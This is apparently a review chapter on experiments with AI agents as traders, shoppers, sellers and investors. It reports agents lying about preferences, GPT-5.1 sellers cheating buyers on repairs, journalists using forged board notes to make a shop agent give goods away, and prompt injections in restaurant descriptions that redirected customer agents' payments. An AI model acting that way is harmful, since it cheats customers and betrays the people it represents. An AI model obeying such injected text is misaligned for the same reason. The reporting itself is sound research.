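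The agents also lied when lying helped them. Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign students to schools, every acceptance is final. Suppose Ana prefers school X to school Y, but X ranks her last. If she lists X first, Y may be full by the time X rejects her, so she does better to list Y first. The agents often found such lies, and those that lied usually got a place at least as good as the one they would have gotten if everyone had been honest. A rule that works tolerably with people because few of them exploit it may therefore fail with agents.

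Central rules also produced stable outcomes more reliably than negotiation. An outcome is stable if no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than their current matches. In one version, agents negotiated with random partners for up to 30 rounds, and at most 60 per cent of outcomes were stable in any setting. With deferred acceptance, at least 86 per cent were stable in every setting. Negotiation improved when applicants could choose whom to talk to, and was nearly perfect in a few settings, but it was still much less reliable than deferred acceptance.

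The agents sometimes named a rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. They may have been honest because their training data described honesty as optimal, rather than because they had worked it out. Recalling the best strategy would be fine for famous rules but less reassuring for new ones. GPT-5.2 also lied more often when the market was described as one for jobs than when it was described as one for schools. Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning turned off, and turning it on might improve the results.

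### Rules, rationality and newer models

In these experiments, efficiency seems to depend on both the market's rules and the traders' rationality. In Chupilkin's results, average efficiency ranges from 56 to 89 per cent across rules and from 57 to 81 per cent across models, but the combination of rule and model matters more than these averages suggest. Gemini, for example, was perfectly efficient in the call market but the least efficient of the four models in the double auction. Random traders needed a minimum of rationality to avoid losses, but beyond that minimum, better bargaining can reduce the total gains. Kaplan's program and GPT-5.4 both waited for a better deal, and a market works poorly when every trader does this.

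It is unclear whether newer models do better. More capable models may learn when to stop haggling, or they may haggle more skilfully. GPT-5 beat the smaller GPT-5 mini under all five of Chupilkin's rules, but GPT-5.4 mini easily beat GPT-5.4 in the longer double auction. Struski and colleagues found partial convergence where a 2024 study by Jia and Yuan had found none, but they also changed the auction's rules. None of these experiments compared successive generations of models in the same market, and all the models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

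Theory doesn't settle this either. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that, under general conditions, any state that a repeated double auction keeps returning to is a competitive equilibrium, possibly after some redistribution of wealth. But the proof assumes that traders bid the prices at which they are indifferent between trading and not trading, so it doesn't cover a buyer who bids low and raises her offer a cent at a time.

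Markets built for people therefore only partly suit machines, but some of the problems look fixable. If offers had to improve by at least 5 cents, closing a $2 gap would take 40 turns instead of 200. An exchange could also hold a call market every few minutes, so agents would only have to submit a price. Or an LLM could work out how much its principal values a good and leave the bidding to a simple program such as ZIP.

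## What happens when AI agents search, bargain and sell for people?

In most markets no auction or matching rule decides who trades with whom, so people have to find partners and agree on terms themselves. In experiments since 2025, AI agents have completed many deals this way, and under good conditions their choices came close to the best available. They have also accepted the first offer they received, cheated customers and given away stock. People with stronger agents got better prices, largely at the expense of the other party.

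### Ordering dinner in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market at Microsoft in which LLMs acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might be asked to find a restaurant with crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. It could search a directory, message restaurants and pay for an offer. Each restaurant's agent knew its menu, prices and amenities, and could answer questions and make offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers also built a market for contractors.

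They scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22. A customer who pays $10 for it gains $12, but one who asked for live music and pays $9 at a restaurant without it loses $9. This overstates her loss, since she still gets the flautas. The market's score is the sum of all customers' utilities. It leaves out the restaurants' profits, so unlike allocative efficiency, it rises when a lower price moves money from a restaurant to a customer.

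When the software gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored very close to the maximum. When agents wrote their own queries for an ordinary text search, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still did better by talking to the businesses than a shopper who picks the cheapest matching menu without asking about amenities.

Longer lists of search results made the agents do worse. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Even so, a long list shouldn't hurt a rational shopper, who could ignore everything after the third result. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and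 did no better.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led to more unsuitable offers early on, which the agents then accepted. In a separate test, agents took the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never took the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor (60 against 13 per cent).

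Taking the first acceptable offer makes sense if waiting would hurt the customer or the offers are all alike. But if agents always do it, a restaurant gains more by replying a second sooner than by cooking better food. A platform could reduce the problem by holding offers for a minute and releasing them together, much as a call market does.

The researchers also planted false claims in business descriptions, such as invented Michelin recognition, fake reviews and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some descriptions contained prompt injections, text that poses as instructions to the customer's agent. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when its description contained a prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tricks, but a strong injection still got the dishonest restaurant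 an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. Newer models may be harder to fool, but attackers can also use newer models to write the injections.

### Shops run by AI

Agents that sell are also easy to fool. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains how the office shop described earlier stopped losing money in most weeks. The shop switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, but much of the improvement came from ordinary business practice. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering, and it was instructed to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

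Anthropic also added a second agent, acting as chief executive, to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots. They were also ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

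The Wall Street Journal let nearly 70 of its journalists use a similar machine. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they twice persuaded the agent to cut every price to zero, the second time with forged notes of a board meeting. The agent also ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and finished more than $1,000 in the red. Because the journalists were trying to break it, the result is better evidence of the worst case than of normal trading. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

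A more realistic trial began in April 2026, when Andon Labs, which had helped run the office shop, opened a store on a San Francisco street. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. In August it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to look up the attendance policy, which Luna had written and then lost track of. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

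By mid-September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. Its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Some of the $40,000 presumably paid for stock and fitting out, and many shops run by people also lose money in their first months. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. If he is right, its owner may not mind the losses much.

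### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents on both sides of trades in real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without human approval. Four versions of the market ran in parallel, and the employees exchanged goods according to one of them. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but a second snowboard was probably worth much less to him than the first.

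In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Because the assignment was random and the same people offered the same things each time, differences in results should mostly come from the model.

Participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them, a large effect given that the average participant in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, counting both purchases and sales. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying, in markets where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for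 the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. But 28 people are too few to show that users can't tell good agents from bad ones, because even a true two-to-one preference for Opus's results would fail to show up clearly more than half the time.

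The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They traded with colleagues, mostly in things they no longer wanted, using money they had just been given. Every agent was a Claude model, and none represented a firm trying to get as much as possible out of its customers. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model can get better terms, but we can't infer from a gap of $2.50 on a $12 item how large the gap would be on a house or a salary. The price estimates also cover only completed deals, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may be too high if Opus found better opportunities.

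### Do better agents create value or take it?

The better prices only moved surplus between people. If the bike's owner values it at $30 and the buyer values it at $80, the sale creates a surplus of $50 whether the price is $38 or $65. A stronger selling agent that raises the price from $38 to $65 moves $27 of that surplus from the buyer to the seller.

The two extra deals may have come at other people's expense rather than adding value. Anthropic counted 782 deals in the four markets, including 186 in the real one, where everyone had Opus. The other three therefore averaged 199. Unless the second all-Opus market had more than 205 deals, the mixed markets averaged at least as many as the all-Opus ones. So it is quite possible that Haiku users lost deals to Opus users while the total stayed about the same. The number of deals also doesn't measure the surplus, since in the earlier three-buyer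 example the wrong pairs could make just as many trades as the right ones.

When some people have better agents than others, goods can go to buyers who value them less, which shrinks the surplus. Suppose the bike's owner values it at $30, Ana at $100 and Ben at $80. If Ben has the faster agent and the owner's agent takes the first acceptable offer, the surplus is $50 instead of $70. Agents in the Microsoft simulation preferred first offers, so this could happen in practice, although Ben could still resell the bike to Ana.

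People may also pay for better agents whose advantages cancel out. By the Project Deal estimates, a seller who switches from Haiku to Opus gains $2.68 per sale, so the upgrade would be worth buying at $2. If the buyer then switches too, the price drops by $2.45, which wipes out almost all of the seller's gain, and both are now paying $2. The upgrades are worth it for the pair only if stronger agents also find trades that weaker ones miss.

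If people really can't tell that their agent is weak, competition won't do much to fix this. A homeowner who sees the neighbours' houses sell for more can change estate agents, but someone who thinks $38 was a fair price for the bike has no reason to look for another agent.

### When the seller knows more

A driver whose mechanic says she needs a new gearbox usually can't check whether he is right. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for what she needs. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated these markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1 playing both buyers and sellers.

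Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the buyer. A minor repair cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while a major repair cost 6 and solved both. Each seller posted a price for each repair. Buyers then chose a seller or stayed away and kept 1.6. Unless the rules prevented it, a seller could do the minor repair and charge for the major one.

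Honest sellers would create an average surplus of ½(10 − 2) + ½(10 − 6) = 6 per buyer, or 24 per round. If sellers always do the minor repair, half the problems remain unsolved and the average falls to ½ × 10 − 2 = 3 per buyer, or 12 per round.

In markets that lasted a single round, sellers with no stated goal charged about 5 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, and no buyers entered. Staying out was sensible, because a buyer who expects to pay 8 for a minor repair loses 3 on average. When a liability rule forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer entered. Sellers still overcharged, but this only transferred money from buyers to sellers.

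The buyers were worse at judging prices when they could check which repair they had received. A seller who charges 3 for the minor repair and 7 for the major one earns 1 either way, so he has no reason to choose the wrong repair. At prices of 4 and 7, he earns more from the minor repair, so buyers should expect to get it every time. They would then gain 5 − 4 = 1 on average, less than the 1.6 they would keep by staying out of the market. In single-round markets with average prices of 4 and 7, all the buyers still entered.

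When the same agents played 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part, but sellers kept cheating. A buyer whose problem remained unsolved could be sure the seller had skimped, yet buyers kept returning as long as prices were low. The table shows the percentage of big problems on which sellers did only the minor repair, both in these markets and in a 2011 experiment in which people played almost the same game.

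| Safeguard | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 99.8 | 1.7 |
| Buyers can recognise sellers from earlier rounds | 64 | 86.7 | 4.6 |
| Buyers can check which repair they got | 53 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Both | 36 | 99.4 | 2.3 |

The safeguards made people considerably more honest but had little effect on GPT-5.1. A one-line instruction to care only about fairness between buyer and seller nearly eliminated skimping, but a garage that profits from cheating has no reason to give its agent that instruction. The AI markets were also more concentrated. Sellers who had any customers served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with one and a half in the human experiment.

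Erlei and Meub report that without safeguards, markets of agents with no stated goal were more efficient than markets of people (47 per cent against 13 per cent). The agents' figure is less reliable than the cheating rates because it also depends on the mix of big and small problems the simulation drew. In another version, sellers told to maximise their own payoff skimped on every big problem. That should produce at most 12 per round on average, but the markets produced about 15, so the simulation must have drawn more small problems than expected. The same markets produced only 9.75 when buyers could recognise sellers. Erlei and Meub attribute the drop to reputation, but the sellers skimped every time in both cases, so the mix of problems probably explains much of it.

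The instructions may also have encouraged the cheating. GPT-5.1 was told to pretend to be a participant and stay in character, and was told that all the other players were AI agents. A model might cheat because it treats this as a game, and still be honest with a real customer.

### Names, reputations and false bidders

Sellers have a reason to behave well when losing a good reputation would hurt their business. A garage that cheats its customers can't easily move to another town, but a cheating AI agent can come back under a new name in seconds. Its owner can also run fifty agents at once and have them praise each other. Or the owner can keep a trusted name and replace the model behind it with a cheaper one, and Project Deal suggests that customers might not notice.

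Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that free names hurt honest newcomers too, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have just changed their names. Newcomers have to accept poor terms until they have earned trust. One remedy is to charge for new names, and another is for a trusted organisation to give each person a single name that they can't replace. The signed credentials and checks for real people described earlier follow the second approach. Credentials could also have exposed the invented Michelin awards if the customers' agents had checked them.

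A marketplace could instead require sellers to pay a deposit and confiscate it if they cheat. In Erlei and Meub's market, a seller saves 4 by doing a minor repair instead of a major one. If a buyer can prove this a quarter of the time, a deposit of 20 makes the expected penalty 5, so cheating is unprofitable. If she can prove it only a tenth of the time, the expected penalty falls to 2 and cheating is profitable again. The marketplace could require a larger deposit, but small honest sellers might not be able to afford it.

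False names can also undermine auction rules that otherwise make honest bidding the best strategy. Suppose two hours of computing time are for sale. Ben values the pair at 10 but one hour alone at nothing. Ana values each hour at 4. If both bid honestly, Ben wins and pays 8, the value Ana would have gained if he hadn't bid.

Now suppose Ana enters as two bidders, each bidding 10 for one hour. Together they outbid Ben. If either of her bidders dropped out, the others could get at most 10, whether Ben took both hours or her remaining bidder took one. Her other bidder already gets 10 when both take part, so neither makes the others worse off, and both pay nothing. Ana gets two free hours worth 8 to her, Ben gets nothing, and the surplus falls from 10 to 8.

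Makoto Yokoo and colleagues proved in 2004 that no auction for combinations of goods can be both immune to this trick and always efficient. A fixed price is immune, because a buyer pays the same total under two names as under one. But the seller has to guess the right price, since Ben buys both hours at 4.50 an hour and nobody buys at 6.

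## Would AI traders make prices more informative?

AI traders will probably make prices reflect public information more fully, because analysing it has become so cheap, but they may not bring more new facts into prices. In a recent model, better AI makes investors trade less on what they find out themselves, and in experiments AI agents often fail to work out what other traders know.

### How prices guide capital

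Price informativeness is how much an observer can learn about an asset's true value from its price. It matters for allocation because managers, lenders and regulators learn from share prices and use them in their decisions, even though trading in existing shares brings a company no money. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a review of this effect by Bond, Edmans and Goldstein.

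Suppose a manager can build a factory for 60. It will be worth 80 if demand is strong and 30 if demand is weak, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The factory is worth 55 on average, so she doesn't build it. But investors who know their local markets trade her company's shares, and a high share price suggests that demand is strong. If the price is always right, she builds only when demand is strong and gains 20 half the time, or 10 on average. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, a factory she builds after seeing a high price is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 on average, so she gains 10 half the time, or 5 on average. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the factory is worth the 60 it costs, and she gains nothing by following the price.

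The price helps her only if it reflects something she doesn't already know. A price that perfectly summarised her company's accounts might help a lender, but it wouldn't help her, because she has already read them.

### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all information if it is costly to get. Suppose a trader who researches a company gains 10(1 − s), where s is the share of traders who have also researched it. She gains 10 if nobody else has, but only 1 if 90 per cent have, because the price already reflects most of what she could learn. Traders keep taking up research until the gain equals the cost. This happens at s = 0.6 if research costs 4, and at s = 0.9 if it costs 1.

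If the price revealed everything as soon as anyone did research, the gain from research would be zero and nobody would pay for it. But then the price would reveal nothing, and research would be worth 10 again. Markets avoid this contradiction because people also trade for other reasons, such as raising money to buy a house. A rising price is therefore never a certain sign of good news, and researchers can profit before everyone else catches up.

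In this example, AI that cuts the cost of research from 4 to 1 raises the share of informed traders from 60 to 90 per cent. This is the simplest argument that AI will make prices more informative, and it is somewhat persuasive, since an LLM can read thousands of company filings cheaply. But AI cuts some costs much more than others, as Simonian (2026) points out in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. An LLM can find an odd fee in a fund's prospectus in minutes, but it can't read a rival's private data and has seen few examples of the complicated contracts behind private loans.

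### When better analysis hides new facts

Suppose one investor visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in public reports. Both may trade profitably, but only the first has brought a new fact to the market. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) shows how AI that is better at finding patterns in public information can reduce the influence of newly discovered facts on the price.

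In this model, all investors have the same public record, and each also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else has. Stronger AI extracts more from the public record. The number of extra shares an investor wants when her private signal improves by one unit is:

response = β / (γv)

Here β is how much the signal changes her forecast of the asset's payoff, v is how uncertain she remains about the payoff, and γ is how much she dislikes risk. If her AI has already inferred strong sales from published data, the supplier's news changes her forecast less, so β falls. Her uncertainty v falls too, which makes her willing to take larger positions. Shimao gives an example in which γ is 1 and better analysis removes three quarters of the uncertainty that the investor's signal could have helped to resolve:

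| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the signal on the forecast (β) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Remaining uncertainty (v) | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Extra shares per unit of good news | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The response halves because β falls by 60 per cent while v falls by only 20 per cent. Part of the payoff depends on events nobody can foresee, so v can't fall as far as β.

An outsider sees only the price, which mixes these responses with random buying and selling. Precision, a measure of how clearly the private news stands out from that random trading, depends on the square of the investors' total response. If every investor in the example switched to the stronger AI, precision would fall to a quarter of its former level.

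Shimao proves that when investors adopt an upgrade that improves forecasts, precision falls in the first round of trading afterward. The proof assumes that private signals concern what drives the payoff and that each AI gives the private signal a fixed weight. If an AI can vary that weight with public conditions, precision can rise instead, as it does in a case Shimao constructs.

The model also gives every investor a free private signal, so it leaves out the decision at the centre of the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, which is whether to pay for information. If investors had to pay to visit the supplier, and what they learned there changed their trades less, fewer would probably go. But an investor who no longer spends her week reading reports has more time to visit suppliers.

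### Who learns from the price

The theorem gives only the direction of the effect. To estimate its size, Shimao calculated prices in an artificial economy where 55 per cent of investors, who had used only the latest economic indicators, start also using three earlier periods of public data. Precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when these investors first trade with the new AI, then to 2.07 once all investors have retrained their forecasts on the new prices, a total drop of 16 per cent.

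Most of the second fall in precision comes from retraining by investors who never upgraded. Precision drops to 1.99 when only those investors retrain, but stays at about 2.27 when only the upgraders do. Presumably the investors with weaker AI can now learn more from the price, so they rely less on their own signals.

This is the other side of Shimao's result. When an advanced AI trades on a pattern in old reports, it moves the price, and people who could never have found the pattern can benefit from the analysis. What a person with simple tools learns from a price therefore has two parts:

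information from the price = new discovery + shared analysis

New discovery is the information the price would add even for someone who had already done the advanced analysis, and shared analysis is the rest of what the price adds. Shared analysis can be negative in general, because advanced analysis sometimes makes a price easier to interpret, but it is positive in this economy. The table gives both parts in nats, a unit of information. A higher number means that the price removes more uncertainty.

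| | Before the upgrade | After upgrade and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New discovery | 0.178 | 0.154 |
| Shared analysis | 0.179 | 0.329 |
| Total for someone with simple tools | 0.357 | 0.484 |

New discovery falls by 13 per cent, but the total information the price gives someone with simple tools rises by 36 per cent. Measured by variance, the price now removes 62 per cent of that person's uncertainty about the economic condition behind the payoff, up from 51 per cent. For someone with advanced tools, it removes 27 per cent, down from 30 per cent.

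This clearly helps a lender with simple tools, but only because the lender can't do the analysis itself, and cheap AI would change that too. Once most lenders have advanced tools, they gain little from shared analysis, and the loss of new discovery matters more. The manager with the factory is already in a similar position, because she knows her own company's records well and needs the price mainly for news from outside.

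The benefit of upgrading also shrinks as others upgrade. An investor gains from extra computing only if it reveals something she couldn't already infer from the price and her own signal. In the calculation, once the 55 per cent have upgraded and everyone has retrained, the benefit to the next investor of upgrading falls by 56 per cent. This follows the same logic as the 10(1 − s) example, with computing in place of research. If the same happens in real markets, spending on trading AI should eventually level off, unless traders find something new to compute.

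Shimao then varied features of the economy such as risk aversion and the amount of random trading. Of 180 versions, 147 passed checks that the market settled into a valid equilibrium, and all 147 showed less new discovery, more information for people with simple tools, and a smaller benefit from upgrading. The other 33 failed the checks, so the results don't cover markets that never settle down.

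Those calculations assume that investors fit their forecasts perfectly. In a separate simulation, small and large neural networks learned from limited data, traded, and retrained six times on the resulting prices. As the large network spread through the same 55 per cent of investors, seeing the price became 12.4 per cent more useful for forecasting dividends with the small network and 6.8 per cent less useful with the large one. The benefit of upgrading from the small network to the large one fell by 44 per cent. These figures are averages of only three training runs, but the benefit of upgrading fell in all three.

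### A test on company earnings

Shimao also used real data on American companies to test whether people with simple tools learn more from prices than people with more advanced ones. The task was to forecast how far a company's next quarterly earnings would differ from what analysts expected. A simple statistical model used 14 facts about the company's accounts and past share price. A richer model used 54 and could find more complicated patterns. Shimao then gave both models the current share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return.

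Across 58,807 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, each for one company in one quarter, the extra market data reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60 per cent and the richer model's by 0.14 per cent. The simple model improved about four times as much overall, and it improved more in seven of the eight years. This is the direction the theory predicts, but both improvements were small.

This supports the idea of shared analysis but doesn't test the more worrying claim, that AI reduces new discovery. Shimao acknowledges that the data don't show which investors adopted AI or what private signals they had. A direct test would need a group of shares that AI traders began trading at a known time, a similar group that they didn't trade, and some measure of private research on both.

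A smaller experiment tested the first step of the mechanism on LLMs. GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol forecast earnings from the same anonymous company data, and Shimao then changed one item, a made-up private research estimate. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6 per cent less in response, and it moved less in 42 of 50 cases. Without the returns, the gap between the models was about half as large. This fits the idea that a better analyst of public data relies less on a private clue. But the two models differ in many ways, and neither was trading.

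### Can AI agents learn from each other's trades?

In Shimao's model, investors know how to draw the right conclusions from a price. In January 2026, Galanis tested whether LLM agents can do this, using 1,772 small prediction markets and eight LLMs, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

In each market, three agents took turns trading a share that paid 1 if a company's profits exceeded 1 million and 0 if they didn't. The outcome depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million, and each fact was equally likely to be yes or no. The agents traded with an automatic market maker, which raised the price as they bought and lowered it as they sold. An agent that thought the share was 75 per cent likely to pay 1 could therefore expect to profit by buying until the price reached 0.75.

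There were four levels of difficulty. At the first three, each agent knew one of the facts:

- **Easy:** the answer is yes if at least two facts are yes. All three are.
- **Medium:** the answer is yes only if all three facts are yes. The third is a no.
- **Hard:** the answer is yes only if all three facts are yes, and they are.
- **Very hard:** the answer is yes only if exactly two facts are yes. All three are, so the answer is no. Each agent knows two facts, and each is missing a different one.

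In the easy market, the first agent knows one yes and should move the price to 0.75. If its fact had been a no, it would have moved the price to 0.25, so the second agent can infer the first agent's fact from the price. The second agent also has a yes of its own, so it now knows of two and should move the price to 1.

The very hard market takes much more thought. The first agent knows that facts B and C are yes. The answer is no if A is also yes and yes if it isn't, so it sets the price at 0.5. The second agent knows A and C, is just as unsure about B, and leaves the price alone. The third agent knows A and B and has to work out C from a price that didn't move. It can reason as follows:

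1. If B and C had both been no, the first agent would have known that the answer was no and set the price at 0. So at least one of them is yes.
2. If C were a no, the second agent would have realised this too and concluded that B was a yes. With A, that makes exactly two, so it would have moved the price to 1.
3. It didn't, so C is a yes. All three facts are yes, and the share is worth nothing.

At every level, the agents together had enough information to know the answer. A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that fully rational traders would bring the price to the truth in all four markets. The table shows the probability of the correct answer implied by the final price in the median market. The middle column shows what that probability would have been if the last agent had ignored everyone else's trades and used only the facts it knew.

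| Level | Last agent ignores other trades | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | almost 1 |
| Medium | 1 | almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The success at the medium level is no evidence that the agents learned from each other, because the last agent knows the fact that settles the question. The easy and hard results are better evidence, because the agents did much better than their own facts alone allowed. At the very hard level, the median market did no better than it would have if the last agent had ignored the other trades. The averages were worse than the medians, because the final prices in some markets put almost all the probability on the wrong answer.

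Stronger models did better, except at the hardest level. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the percentage of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth, both for these models and for the four January teams whose models had the highest benchmark scores.

| Level | Top January teams | April models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0 | 80.6 |
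| Medium | 86.8 | 100.0 |
| Hard | 43.8 | 51.4 |
| Very hard | 22.2 | 16.7 |

The drop at the very hard level could easily be chance, since each figure comes from about 144 markets. The change in how the markets failed is clearer. Across all the January teams, 30.3 per cent of very hard markets were confidently wrong, compared with 10.4 per cent in April, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 37.6 to 66.0 per cent. The stronger April models still didn't find the answer more often. A manager using the price to decide about a factory would be badly misled less often, but would usually learn nothing from it.

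The very hard market is a version of a well-known puzzle in which girls try to work out the colour of their own hats. The January models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading. Letting the agents post comments, giving them more rounds or telling them to plan ahead made no detectable difference to accuracy. Galanis also gave agents in another 1,728 markets a summary of earlier markets, and this made no detectable difference either.

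In laboratory games, most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think, and Galanis concludes that the agents have roughly the same limit. The comparison is indirect because no people traded in these markets. The best models of December 2026 are also more capable than any tested here, and may well solve a three-step puzzle.

Real markets may need less of this reasoning. If a thousand traders each know a company's sales in one town, the share price can come close to the company's true value even if they all trade only on their own figures, because their errors tend to cancel out. Learning from other people's trades matters more when facts have to be combined. For example, a new drug may be worth nothing unless it gets both a licence and a factory, and one trader may know about the licence while another knows about the factory.

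### Evidence from earlier trading software

Economists have also studied how simpler trading algorithms affect prices. Galanis cites Hendershott and colleagues (2011) and Brogaard and colleagues (2014) as evidence that algorithmic and high-frequency trading improve price discovery, the process by which information gets into prices. Weller (2018), by contrast, found that algorithmic trading can discourage investors from acquiring information, so prices reflect less information about companies' underlying value.

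Trading algorithms can make prices reflect announced news faster while discouraging the research that would get information into prices earlier. When a company announces its results, algorithms can move the price to the right level in a fraction of a second. But an investor who spent a month researching those results beforehand has to buy a lot of shares to make the work pay. If algorithms detect her buying and raise the price, she makes less profit and may not do the research next time.

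The Grossman–Stiglitz example shows why the overall effect is uncertain. Suppose AI lowers the cost of research from 4 to 3, but other traders' algorithms halve the gain from research, from 10(1 − s) to 5(1 − s). The share of informed traders then falls from 60 to 40 per cent. If the cost had fallen to 1 instead, the share would have risen to 80 per cent.

Galanis also cites Dugast and Foucault (2025), who found that an abundance of data makes prices more informative. All this evidence is useful but indirect. High-frequency programs mostly analyse prices and orders, whereas LLMs can also read contracts and news, so they compete more directly with investors who do a month of research. Informed traders might also deliberately trade less on what they know if their software learns to collude.

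### The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis

Simonian is more pessimistic and thinks inexpensive analysis could introduce many errors into prices. His "algorithmic market hypothesis" holds that "current prices reflect the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information", rather than the information itself, as in the traditional efficient market hypothesis. His argument is conceptual, and its simulations use hypothetical numbers.

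He worries most about false patterns. An investor with an LLM can easily test 10,000 possible signals, such as whether companies whose managers speak more precisely earn higher returns. If none of them works, about 500 will still look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Suppose instead that 100 are real and the test finds 80 of them. It will also pick out about 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 14 per cent of its discoveries are real. If many traders find the same false pattern, their buying moves the price and makes the pattern look real for a while.

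Statisticians can correct for this, for instance by requiring much stronger evidence when they run many tests, but they then miss some real but weak signals. Simonian therefore expects the main expense to shift from finding patterns to checking them. LLMs make checking harder because developers keep changing them. If a strategy needs two years of results to test and the model behind it changes every six months, no version lasts long enough to be tested. Firms can keep using an old version, but then they miss the improvements.

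Markets also partly correct for false patterns. Trades based on them carry no real information, like those of the person selling shares to buy a house, so a better-informed trader can profit from them. More such trading raises the reward for proper research. This works less well if the researchers use the same AI models and share the same mistakes, and Simonian expects large investors to converge on similar models.

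The hypothesis is hard to test. If "dominant" just means the interpretation that sets the price, the hypothesis is true by definition. To test it, economists would have to identify the dominant models in advance and predict particular errors from them. Simonian also treats a large gap between the values that a text-reading AI and a price-reading AI put on a share as evidence of inefficiency. At least one of the models must be wrong in that case, but the market price might still be right.

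In the most extreme case Simonian describes, AI systems trade only on each other's habits. A drug company's shares might then move because one model has learned that another overvalues biotech companies, regardless of the drug trial results. He accepts that prices could not drift from real values without limit, because companies eventually pay dividends, are bought or close. Someone who pays 50 for a share that reliably pays 10 a year earns 20% a year however the models trade. But this correction can take years, and in that time an overpriced company can raise money and build factories that nobody needs.

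## Can AI sellers and traders keep prices uncompetitive without agreeing to?

In simulations, AI sellers can keep prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages, and AI traders can do something similar in financial markets. Whether they do depends heavily on the software, the number of sellers and what each can see. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it is hard to apply when prices stay high without one.

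### Why a seller might not undercut

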